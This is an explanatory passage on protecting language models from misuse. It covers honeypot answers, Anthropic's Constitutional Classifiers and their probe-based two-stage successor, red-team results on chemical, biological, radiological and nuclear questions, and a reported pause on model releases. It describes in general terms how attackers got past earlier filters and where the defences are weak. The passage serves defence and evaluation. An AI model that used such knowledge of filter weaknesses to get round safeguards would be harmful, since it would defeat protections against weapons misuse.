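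The method depends on attackers not being able to easily tell a useful answer from a useless one. The adaptive attacker learned from judges such as HarmBench's, which honeypots often fool. An expert who checks each answer could discard the honeypots and keep trying. Honeypots also didn't consistently help when the attacker optimised embeddings on a large collection of useful harmful answers.

The model loses at most about 1.5 points on standard tests of ability. These tests don't measure what happens when it mistakes a legitimate question for a harmful one. A honeypot could then give a chemistry student convincing nonsense, whereas after a refusal the student would at least know that the model hadn't answered. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, mostly improved slightly, which suggests that this rarely happens with everyday questions.

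### Classifiers around the model

A filter can protect a model without changing its weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system with two such filters. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new training data.

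The first system refused 0.38% of real requests and increased compute use by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports three changes that reduced the compute the filters needed and made them harder to get past.

One classifier now judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can recognise harmful answers whose meaning depends on the question.

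**Checking in two stages.** A first filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The first filter's mistakes matter less because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations the chat model has already computed. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate language model. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Its errors differ from those of the second-stage classifier, so combining the two scores works better than using either alone.

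Red teams then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure of the filters if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost of filtering | Attempts | Serious failures | Real requests refused |
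|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because the final system's failure rate is based on a single serious failure. At the rate of the first system in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none if attempts were independent.

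In about 1,700 hours of work, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. No attack did so in the main test of the two-stage system either, but experts working outside that test later found some that did, with substantial effort and automated tools. With more time, attackers might also succeed against the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured detection on about 7,000 saved attack attempts. When its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The attempts were fixed in advance, so this was not an adaptive test.

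The final system refuses one request in 2,000, a rate most users would never notice. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so refusals fall unevenly across topics. If 1% of requests concerned sensitive areas of biology and chemistry, and all the refusals fell among them, the system would refuse 5% of those requests.

Like circuit breakers, these filters need a list of forbidden outputs instead of a list of attacks. They can stop a new kind of attack if the content it produces is on the list and the classifiers recognise that content in whatever form it takes. Neither method can stop errors that aren't harmful in themselves, such as a mislabelled photograph.

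### Delaying release

When filters aren't good enough, a developer can also withhold the model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. The company's chief executive had announced the pause that day in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on its developers' safeguards and on how they test them. He doesn't support stopping AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

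Delaying a model's release protects against public misuse of that model through any kind of attack, but it also delays ordinary work that people would have used the model for. It does not protect models that are already public. To end the delay safely, the developer has to judge from incomplete tests when the filters are ready.
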